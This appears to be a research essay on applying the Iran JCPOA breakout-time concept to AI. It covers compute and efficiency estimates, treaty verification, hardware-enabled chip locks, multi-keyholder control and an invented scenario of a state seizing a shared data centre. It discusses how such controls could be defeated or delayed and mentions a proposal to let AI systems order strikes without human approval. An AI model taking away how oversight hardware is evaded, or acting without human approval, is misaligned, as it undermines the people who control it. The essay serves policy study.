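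In an October interview with Reuters, US Vice President JD Vance asked why Iran needed uranium enriched to 60% if it did not want a bomb, and called for "something meaningful on their enrichment capacity", as quoted in DeCamp's *Vance Suggests US Would Accept Iran Reducing Uranium Enrichment* (2026). He also said Iran must not rebuild its destroyed enrichment plants, according to Geo News' *US VP Vance says Iran must cut enrichment to end war* (2026).

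In 2025 Witkoff called enrichment "the redline". Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) left open whether Vance was retreating from the demand for zero enrichment or only describing first steps. Vance did not say how many months from a bomb Iran should be.

In November, Rezaei said Iran would not let even a single particle of enriched material leave the country (The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*). On 1 December, Trump told reporters that the United States was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" (Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*). So by then the two governments had no agreed target, either for breakout time or for the size of Iran's enriched stockpile.

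### Eighteen months without inspections

Removing the stock or banning enrichment is easier to describe than a breakout target, but inspectors would still have to establish that Iran had declared everything. If they accounted for 90% of the 440 kg, the missing 44 kg would be nearly enough for a bomb. Furlong reports in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* that former officials who had worked on earlier talks expected verification to be difficult.

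The IAEA twice seemed close to regaining access to Iran's nuclear sites. In September 2025, it and Iran agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures, but Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said later that week that the agreement "does not create any access" (Modern Ghana's *Nuclear watchdog hails new deal with Iran, but inspections remain on hold*). After the June 2026 memorandum, Grossi said of the inspections, "This is going to happen." Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that Iran would discuss the enrichment sites only as part of a final agreement (Mint's *IAEA chief says Iran's nuclear sites will be inspected*).

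In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. By November, inspectors still had access to almost no declared sites except the Bushehr power station (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). They were especially worried about an enrichment plant at Esfahan that Iran had declared just before the 2025 war. They had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*).

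Iran said it was keeping inspectors out because of the attacks. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued that governments could not bomb its sites and then demand detailed information about them (Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). The United States and its European partners replied that there was no technical reason to exclude inspectors. Iran remained legally bound to admit them, but the strikes had given it a practical reason to refuse, because anyone who learned where the uranium was could try to destroy it.

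Satellites could fill only part of the gap, because they can photograph a truck but cannot show whether it is carrying 60% uranium. In August 2026, recent images showed no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment or tried to recover the buried uranium. In November, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Esfahan tunnels and asked for access to measure the material there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

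The lack of inspections also made it harder to use breakout time as a deadline. Inspectors at Natanz and Fordow would probably have noticed an attempt within about a week. At a secret plant, Iran might be several weeks into a six-week breakout before anyone found out. Stephen N R notes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that there was no verified evidence that Iran had moved closer to a bomb, but the IAEA could not tell whether it had enriched any of the uranium further.

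The estimates published in August 2026 were therefore conditional. Acton thought Iran could produce a bomb in less than a year, and perhaps "substantially less". The Arms Control Association said Iran could make enough material for one within weeks if it regained its stock and had about 100 advanced centrifuges. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations declined to estimate how long Iran would take to fully rebuild the programme.

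In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency could estimate Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week" because inspectors had recently measured Iran's uranium and seen its centrifuges running. By late 2026 analysts had the same formula but could not say whether Iran was weeks or more than a year from having enough material for a bomb. To narrow that range, they needed inspectors to find and weigh the uranium cylinders.

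## Proposals to set a breakout time for AI

In September 2026, shortly before an expected summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, one writer proposed online that governments pause AI development and model the pause on the JCPOA. Governments would aim to keep AI breakout time above a minimum. AI breakout time here means the time a capable actor would need to get from permitted AI models and computing power to a defined dangerous capability.

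### A target of two to three years

Most proposals for a pause set a fixed limit. Governments could freeze every company at its present level, ban models with certain abilities, or cap the computation used in a training run, the process of building a model from data. The writer thought that such limits might be too close to the point of danger. Developers already use AI models to help build the next ones, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability should take less time than the fifth before it. A harmless model could still leave a violator so close to a dangerous one that nobody would catch them in time.

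The writer therefore wanted to base the limit on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from what was permitted to what was dangerous. The dangerous capabilities were full "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system develops its own successors without human help, and the ability to enable biological weapons attacks on people.

The target was at least two to three years, because estimates of AI progress are uncertain. Governments that planned for three years but had only one would still have a year to respond, whereas if they planned for one, they might have only four months. The writer admitted that the choice of a year was partly arbitrary, and pointed out that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. As with Iran, no one calculated how long detection, decision and action would take.

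Governments could set the breakout time by limiting both models and chips, much as the JCPOA limited enriched uranium and centrifuges. The permitted models would determine where a violator starts, and the permitted chips would determine how fast it could advance from there. A pause that allowed OpenAI's GPT-6 and N chips per organisation might give the same breakout time as one that stopped at Fable 5.0, an earlier model from Anthropic, and allowed 2N chips.

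The writer thought developers were only one to two years from full recursive self-improvement, so reaching the target would already require giving up some existing capabilities. The writer suggested destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and the model can't run without them. But violators could still start from the best models with public weights, which the writer put six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding that gap to the one to two years gives 18 to 32 months. At the low end, destroying every private model would still leave the pause short of two years, and limits on chips would have to make up the difference.

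The limits would also tighten when methods improved. If someone leaked a technique that made training 20% more efficient, the authority running the pause might withdraw the most capable permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone released the weights of a model above the limit, the authority would cut the number of chips each organisation could hold.

The writer thought the JCPOA had collapsed for reasons that had little to do with this design. That is fair for the American withdrawal in 2018, but less convincing for the years of Iranian breaches that followed, when other governments could not agree on a response. A pause with adjustable limits would require governments to agree on a response repeatedly.

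### No equivalent of enrichment theory

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) had already published an objection to this kind of target in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. They noted that nuclear inspectors can use breakout time to decide how often to visit a plant because they know how much uranium and how many centrifuges it has. For AI, they argued, "we do not have anything like a mature science of predicting improvements". New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and researchers have a poor understanding of how the amount of training computation affects performance.

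Writing the AI calculation in the same form as the one for uranium shows what is missing. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which plays the part of separative work. If a run needs C operations and a developer has N chips that each do s useful operations a second, the run takes

C / (N × s) seconds

Inspectors could establish N and s, as they did for Iran's centrifuges. The table assumes that an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

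| H100 chips | Run of 10²⁴ operations | Run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 4 weeks |

The problem is that nobody knows C, the number of operations a dangerous AI capability would take. It could be 10²⁴, 10²⁶ or many more, and a developer with 10,000 chips would need three days for 10²⁴ but nine months for 10²⁶. Estimates of Iran's breakout time differed by a factor of about three depending on how much uranium a bomb was assumed to need. The proposal plans for three years to be sure of one, which allows for only a threefold error.

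The September proposal drew a different contrast, describing uranium enrichment as more predictable than AI progress because every pound takes the same work, whereas AI progress speeds up near the end. Enrichment speeds up too, as Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium showed, so a permitted AI model resembles a permitted stock of enriched uranium more closely than the proposal suggested. Both contain work that a violator would not have to repeat. But engineers can calculate how much work a uranium stock contains, and the stock does not help them design better centrifuges.

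### A run that gets shorter every year

C also falls over time, because developers find training methods and data that produce the same abilities with less computation. If methods become g times as efficient each year, a run that would take T months today will take

T / gᵗ months

if it starts t years from now.

Suppose a banned training run would take 12 months on the permitted chips, and methods become three times as efficient each year. Without any added chips, the same run would take 12 / 3 = 4 months after one year and 12 / 9 = about 1.3 months after two. Iran, by contrast, could shorten its breakout time only by adding centrifuges or uranium, which inspectors could see.

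The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, for which the research institute Epoch AI compared 231 language models. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about three times a year, based on the falling cost of running models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study.

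Other estimates lie well outside that range. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a figure of only 1.6 times a year, but for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gave a best guess of ten times a year and thought the true rate was probably between two and 50. The highest estimate, 60 times a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least computation that any model had used to reach each level of a capability index, and one way of averaging the results produced that figure.

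| Source of estimate | Efficiency gain a year | 12-month run, started a year later | Started two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 times | 7½ months | 4½ to 5 months |
| Epoch AI, 231 models | About 3 times | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| MIRI | 60 times | 6 days | 2 to 3 hours |

These estimates do not all measure the same thing. MIRI's figure of 60 times a year is for "catch-up" progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a level falls once somebody has reached it. Latecomers know that the goal is achievable and can often train on the output of a stronger model. Someone trying to build the first dangerous model would have neither advantage, so MIRI's figure is probably too high for that case. It is more relevant to the idea of destroying GPT-6, because anyone rebuilding that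 model would already know it could be built.

A pause might itself slow gains from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, much of the measured improvement came from using more computation, and a cap on chips would limit further gains. The evidence is thin, however. Ho pointed out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations and that the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. He also noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

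If efficiency does keep rising, a violator has a reason to wait. With efficiency tripling each year, a run that takes 12 months today would take only four if started a year from now. A violator who waited that year would finish four months later, but other governments would have eight fewer months to notice the run and stop it. If efficiency rose 60-fold each year, waiting could even bring the finish forward. A violator who waited four months could then complete the run in three, finishing after seven months instead of 12.

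If efficiency improved threefold a year, governments would have to cut the permitted chips by two thirds every year, or keep withdrawing models, to hold the breakout time at 12 months. A 20% improvement, the size of the leak in the September proposal's example, would occur every two months, or every 16 days at the 60-fold rate. The proposal expected a ban on efficiency research to prevent most of these improvements, which would make the adjustments much rarer. The breakout time would then depend on enforcing a ban on ideas, and the JCPOA offers little guidance on how to do that.

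Sudden advances would be harder to handle than steady ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would shorten a 12-month run to seven weeks.

### Warning time in the treaty proposals

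The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI sets no minimum breakout time. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The coalition would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and would check for it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that the coalition could enforce this ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

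According to the earlier table, 16 hidden chips would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 10,000 chips could do it in three days. Crossing that threshold would not be dangerous in itself, since developers had already trained models with several times as much computation. But the difference in time shows that the draft protects much better against a small secret project than against a government that openly breaks the rules.

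Scher and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips might make breakout time "too short" for others to intervene. They write that if the world decommissioned its chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's models, and relies on inspections and willingness to enforce the rules. Negotiators with Iran made a similar choice when they allowed limited enrichment instead of banning it.

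*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives falling computation requirements as a reason to widen inspections. If requirements fall by a factor of three each year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors must therefore either monitor a large share of the world's chips from the start or extend their coverage every year.

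A pause on AI may become unenforceable as dangerous training runs need fewer chips. *Is a pause enforceable*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, examines eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI treaty. It estimates that a pause would hold as long as a dangerous run needed more than about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, though this figure might be higher if people actively hid their chips. If such a run needs 100,000 today, the number would fall to 10,000 in about two years at the threefold rate, one year at Ho's tenfold rate, and seven months at MIRI's rate.

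In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, asked whether a warning would come soon enough to be useful. He imagined an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. If inspectors discovered a prohibited run only after the developer had trained and copied the model, he wrote, the result would be "information, not a warning". He wanted chips to report on their use during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

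The penalties matter as much as the sensors. Daley recalled that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government could accept, not a finding from seismology. The six powers made the same kind of judgment when they settled on a year for Iran. Daley also expected resistance to closer monitoring, because the same data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors who learn enough to rule out a banned run may also learn how fast a rival can mobilise its computing power.

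Late detection is much worse for AI than for uranium because AI models can be copied. After a nuclear breakout, others may still find the cylinders of gas or bomb the workshops before there is a weapon. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the weights of the largest public models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Using a dangerous model for a biological attack might still require people and laboratories, but an AI that could improve itself would mainly need more chips.

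Barnett adds that a government could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove it to a rival. This is a serious problem for the September proposal, which relies on destroying weights both to reach its target and to restore it when methods improve. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they cannot confirm that no one has kept a copy of the weights on a drive.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse drew a different conclusion from the lack of a predictive science. They wanted chips with built-in processors that would block prohibited work before it happened, because computations don't leave physical traces like those inspectors find in an enrichment plant. If the chips were secure, governments would depend much less on warning time. But the chips had not yet been built at scale, and the large stock of ordinary chips would remain.

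### Chips already in place

Iran had no nuclear weapons when it signed the JCPOA, and its centrifuges took years to install. An AI pause, by contrast, would begin with huge data centres already running, and under some proposals they would keep growing.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. From about 2030, companies would stop adopting more powerful software but continue to add chips. Tom Davidson criticised this in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, comparing the chips to fuel piled up near a fire. By his reading of the plan, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimated that each tenfold increase would make AI's self-improvement about five times as fast. At that rate, self-improvement would be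 about 25 times as fast by 2033 and 625 times as fast by 2040, so a process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Nobody can test the fivefold figure, and the result depends heavily on it. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the year would shrink to about three weeks by 2040 instead of 14 hours. Both periods would be too short for the kind of diplomacy that critics of the JCPOA thought might take seven to ten months.

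Plan A would let each country destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. Davidson doubted that a violation would be detected and the data centres destroyed within days, but he worried most about the decision to strike, because the government that had kept to the deal would have to wreck its own economy as well as its rival's, with no assurance of catching up. He thought a few days of deliberation could be fatal, and one remedy he raised was to let AI systems order the bombing without human approval.

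Davidson leaned towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, which would lengthen the breakout time of an open violator. But better software is more likely than chips to leak to secret projects. *Additional research for Plan A* recognises that a version of the plan based on limiting computing power might be easier to enforce.

### Where the comparison holds

Chips are in some ways easier to control than centrifuges. According to the September proposal, the specialised materials for centrifuges generally have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. It produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on a single German company, Carl Zeiss, for the optics. Governments could track those sales far more easily than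 purchases of steel or carbon fibre. Barnett thinks that tracking new chips would be much easier than finding those already sold.

A large training run is also hard to hide. It occupies thousands of chips and uses a great deal of power and cooling, so it can be detected before the model is finished. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with preparation, most of the foreseeable problems of checking such runs through hardware would be ones that nuclear arms control had already solved. The argument covers only AI development that needs a great deal of computation, and rising efficiency reduces that need.

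Most existing chips are in very large data centres, and sales records could help trace the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post sympathetic to the plan, reports an estimate that governments could find 98.5% of them. That would be a better record than inspectors had in Iran after the strikes. But the danger depends on the number of missing chips, just as it depended in Iran on the kilograms of missing uranium. For every million H100s in the world, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000. If one actor could gather them, they would exceed the 10,000 at which a pause might stop being enforceable.

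Good inspections would not remove the political risk either. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objected that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give governments a reason to stay in an agreement as their leaders and relative power change. The United States, for example, left the JCPOA even though Iran was keeping to its limits.

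## What the debate implies for shared control of AI computing power

Friedman's objection applies to any agreement that a government can leave. Some proposals would make leaving slower through multi-keyholder control, in which AI computing hardware runs, or keeps running, only with the approval of several independent parties. A government could still abandon the agreement, but it could not immediately use the machines by itself. As with Iran, the delay would be useful only if somebody acted during it.

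### Keys, licences and locations

In the simplest version, each party holds a secret cryptographic key, and a large training run starts only after the parties sign the request with their keys. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares this to the rule that two people must authorise a nuclear launch. Some proposals require every party to sign and others only a majority. With five keyholders, requiring every signature lets any one of them block a run that the other four want, while requiring a majority means that a government that wants a dangerous run has to persuade only two others.

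Another version uses licences that expire. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding small circuits throughout a chip that let it work only if they have recently received authorisation. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place, so the chip has to stop by default. Ansari describes a milder scheme in which a chip with an expired licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that would send out records of their work and lose some functions if no confirmation came back in time.

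Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply the same idea to rules built into the chips. All the approving governments would have to sign each change, and each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months. If the governments could not agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one, so no single government could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. With only three approvers, however, two could still make demands of the third together.

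The parties could also spread the machines across several countries. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a hypothetical joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Half its data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other member countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights. One reason for such a project, according to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, is to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

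### What engineers have built

Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close each was to use in April 2026. The table gives the ratings that matter most for shared control.

| Measure | Rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres | Usable now |
| Cloud companies refuse service to a customer | Usable now |
| A chip proves roughly where it is by answering timed signals | Near term |
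| A chip counts its own operations in a way its owner cannot alter | Needs research and development |
| A chip stops when its licence expires | Needs research and development |
| Several parties must approve a training run | Speculative, with no prototype |

Some of the underlying technology is already in everyday use. CNAS, an American think tank, mentions the hardware that stops an iPhone from installing unauthorised apps and the system Google uses to check remotely that nobody has compromised its chips (CNAS, 2024). Intel has sold a product that unlocks chip features by licence. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* describes a demonstration, built with the company Mithril Security, in which a customer could run a confidential AI model without being able to copy it. But it notes that few projects had used such features to govern AI.

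These products mostly protect a company from hackers or its own customers. Keyholders would need protection from a government that controlled the building, which is much harder to provide. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* described chips that would resist tampering by states and allow "genuinely multilateral control" of advanced AI. The fuller design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) puts a supervising processor and the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, but the paper says early versions may have to compromise on security.

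Ansari quotes an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that could reliably measure their own use. It would take another four years for enough of them to reach data centres. That makes five and a half to eight years, several times longer than the one to two years the September proposal expected before full recursive self-improvement.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about checking compliance with rules than about locking chips. They judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their plan would add simple checking hardware to existing data centres and create a separate data centre that all sides had inspected and trusted. This would show the parties whether someone was breaking the rules,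 but they would still have to stop any violation themselves.

Even a fully developed lock would probably only delay a government that held the machines. With enough time and skilled staff, the government might get them running again without the other keyholders. Ansari treats states as the hardest opponents and argues that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, much as IAEA seals do, rather than hardware that nobody could defeat.

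### An invented seizure

The test used for Iran can show how much such a delay would be worth. The following case is invented, including all its times.

Suppose five countries share control of a data centre in Country A with 100,000 H100 chips, which need a licence that all five must renew every day. Country A's government wants to train a dangerous model, so it sends soldiers to seize the building, and the other four countries refuse to renew the licence. Training the model would take the chips four weeks. The other four countries would need one week to establish what has happened, three to agree on a response and five to carry it out.

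Country A cannot finish until it has restored the machines and completed the training run. The others' useful warning is therefore

restoration time + running time − detection time

If restoring the machines takes two weeks, the warning is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 weeks. The response takes eight weeks, so it comes three weeks too late. If restoring them takes six months (26 weeks), the warning is 26 + 4 − 1 = 29 weeks, and the response is complete with 21 weeks to spare.

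The next table changes one assumption at a time. An eight-week response succeeds only where the warning is longer than eight weeks.

| Assumption | Warning with two-week restoration | Warning with six-month restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Country A only needs to run a stored model for a week | 2 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Better methods cut the training run by two thirds | 2⅓ weeks | 26⅓ weeks |
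| Country A holds only a fifth of the chips | 21 weeks | 45 weeks |
| The others notice only when the training run begins | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| The licence still has three months left | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |

The six-month lock passes the test in four of the six cases, and the two-week lock passes in only one. But in the last two rows, the strength of the lock makes no difference, because poor inspection or a generous licence would cancel out the extra months.

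### A responder with a plan

The eight-week response would require the four governments to act much faster than governments did over Iran. Britain, France and Germany took six and a half months just to start a formal dispute over breaches that Iran had announced. Hayden and colleagues' account implied that new sanctions would take seven to ten months, or about 30 to 43 weeks. At that speed, even the 29 weeks of warning would be too short.

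If the four governments could respond in three weeks, the two-week lock would be enough, with two weeks to spare. Cutting five weeks from the response would help as much as adding five weeks to the lock, and would not require a new kind of chip. The agreement could name the officials who must act, the evidence they need and the action they will take. The governments could then rehearse the response.

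Expiring licences would give the other keyholders one response prepared in advance. After the seizure, they could stop renewing licences for Country A's other data centres, so that Country A lost computing power there. The JCPOA's snapback procedure also made the penalty the default, but a government still had to start it, whereas a licence would expire without anyone acting.

The other governments would still face political pressure to keep renewing the licences, because the same machines might serve hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses. They might renew them "temporarily" while talks continued.

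Aarne and Petrie also point out that if one country escaped the rules built into its chips, its rivals' chips would still obey them, and the rivals might need time to remove the restrictions. An agreement that relied on inspection alone would let rivals respond sooner. They therefore think such an agreement would probably be more stable, provided that inspectors could detect violations quickly. Because of this possible delay, keyholders should not rely on catching up in an AI race as their response to a seizure.

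### Concessions before the breach

A country that hosts a shared data centre could weaken the controls one step at a time, as Iran did with the JCPOA's limits, but without touching the hardware. It might ask for longer licences because a missed renewal had interrupted important work. Later it might ask for fewer inspections to protect commercial secrets. Each request could be reasonable, and the host might not yet have decided to seize anything.

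The last row of the table shows how much one concession could shorten the warning time. Suppose the keyholders agree to renew the licence every three months instead of every day. A government that seized the building just after a renewal could finish the four-week run before the licence expired, without having to defeat the lock. The others would then have three weeks of warning, whether restoration would have taken two weeks or six months.

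Keyholders should therefore recalculate the warning time before granting each concession, and refuse any that would leave them less time than they need to respond. They could also punish small violations less severely than by snapback. After a missed inspection, for example, they could renew the licence for a day instead of a week, then return to weekly renewals once the inspectors had been let in.

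### Estimates that go out of date

More efficient training methods would shorten the seizer's training run, much as better centrifuges shortened Iran's breakout time, but they would not directly shorten the time needed to restore the machines. In the invented case, cutting the run by two thirds halves the warning time with the two-week lock but reduces it by only a tenth with the six-month lock. A strong lock would therefore lose less of its value to such advances than a limit on the number of chips would.

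Restoration time could still fall for other reasons, such as better tools for engineers and help from AI systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise limits on training computation, lowering a limit when tests show that a model has reached a given level of ability with less computation than before. Keyholders would need a similar review of the lock, in which independent engineers tested sample machines and reported confidentially how long they took to defeat it.

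### Delay without inspection

Hardware that reveals tampering is of little use if nobody can inspect it. The fifth row of the table describes a host that does the restoration work in secret, so the others learn of it only when the training run begins. They then have only the four weeks of the run to respond, however long the lock held. Estimates of Iran's breakout time became similarly unreliable after it excluded inspectors.

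Aarne and Petrie expect inspections to remain necessary even for chips with built-in rules. They would start at the factory, with detailed tests on perhaps one finished device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63%. Inspectors would also have to know where the chips went afterwards. The draft proposal *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* would add checking equipment to existing data centres, but it acknowledges that the system would fail if governments could build data centres that inspectors knew nothing about. A state with enough hidden chips would have no need to seize the shared ones.

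The response can also end inspections, as the strikes on Iran did in 2025. If the four keyholders bombed or sabotaged part of the seized data centre, they would probably have to judge the next threat without access. They should decide beforehand whether the attack would destroy enough machines to justify losing access.

### What uranium had that locks lack

The physics of enrichment gave both sides of the Iran debate a common formula, so they could trace their disagreements to specific assumptions.

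No comparable calculation exists for a lock, and no public record shows how long such controls hold against a state. The two restoration times in the invented case differ by a factor of 13, and a keyholder could not tell from published work which was closer to the truth. American officials promised a breakout time of at least a year for Iran, but a government without such a calculation or record could not responsibly promise "at least six months" for a lock.

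Progress would also be harder to follow. Enriched uranium accumulates steadily, so inspectors could weigh it and estimate how much work remained. A team trying to restore locked machines might produce no measurable results for months and then suddenly succeed. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a single design flaw could let one country free a great many chips quickly. They think even the possibility of such a one-sided failure might make some governments reject chips with built-in rules.

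The effect of spreading the machines across countries is easier to calculate because it requires only a count of the chips. If each of the five countries holds 20,000 of the 100,000 chips, a country that seizes its own share needs 20 weeks for a run that would take four weeks on all of them. That raises the warning from the two-week lock to 21 weeks. Under Forethought's plan, the benefit would be smaller in the case of the United States, which would host half the chips and need eight weeks for the run instead of four.

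This protection is also limited, because the seizing country might add its own chips, and a fifth of the machines could be enough to run an already trained model. Splitting the model weights among the founders is meant to address the second danger, because no country would hold a complete copy. Until better locks exist, keyholders would have stronger reason to rely on where the chips and weights are than on an untested number of months.

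### Whether a short delay is worth having

Without a lock, soldiers who seized a data centre could use it the same day. A lock that delayed them by two weeks would at least make their government's intentions plain, because the government could hardly blame a technical fault if it began restoring machines after four partners had refused to license them.

The delay could matter most inside the country concerned. Somebody would have to order engineers to do the work, pay for it and guard the building. During those two weeks, engineers could refuse, officials could warn the legislature, and a court could order the work to stop. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If a small group relies on speed for protection, even a short delay gives its opponents a chance to intervene.

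A simple model from Aarne and Petrie shows when this chance would discourage a seizure. Two rivals can keep an agreement, which is worth 1 to each of them, or race for control of AI. Winning the race is worth U. There is a probability p that the race ends in a catastrophe worth nothing to either, and the loser also gets nothing. If the first to break the agreement wins with probability w whenever no catastrophe occurs, breaking it pays only when

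U × (1 − p) × w > 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest U = 1.5 and p = 0.1. With those values, a violator would need more than a 74% chance of winning (w) for a seizure to be worthwhile. If winning were worth twice as much as the agreement (U = 2), a 56% chance would be enough. A delay helps by giving others time to reduce w. If they don't use that time, w barely changes and the seizure remains as attractive as before.

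That is also the main argument against short delays. A government that has already replaced independent judges and chosen loyal engineers could use the two weeks undisturbed. Other countries might protest and wait, as they did for most of the six years in which Iran exceeded the JCPOA's limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that people ignore rules that nobody enforces. A weak lock could even do harm if it led governments to allow a larger data centre, or to put off deciding how they would respond if the centre were seized.

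The value of a two-week delay therefore depends on who would have to use it. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, and officials can refuse an unlawful instruction immediately, so two weeks could be enough where the courts are independent and no single person commands all the security forces. If the whole government supported the seizure, only foreign governments could stop it. In the hypothetical case they would have five weeks, and nothing in their handling of Iran suggests they could decide and act that quickly without a plan agreed in advance.
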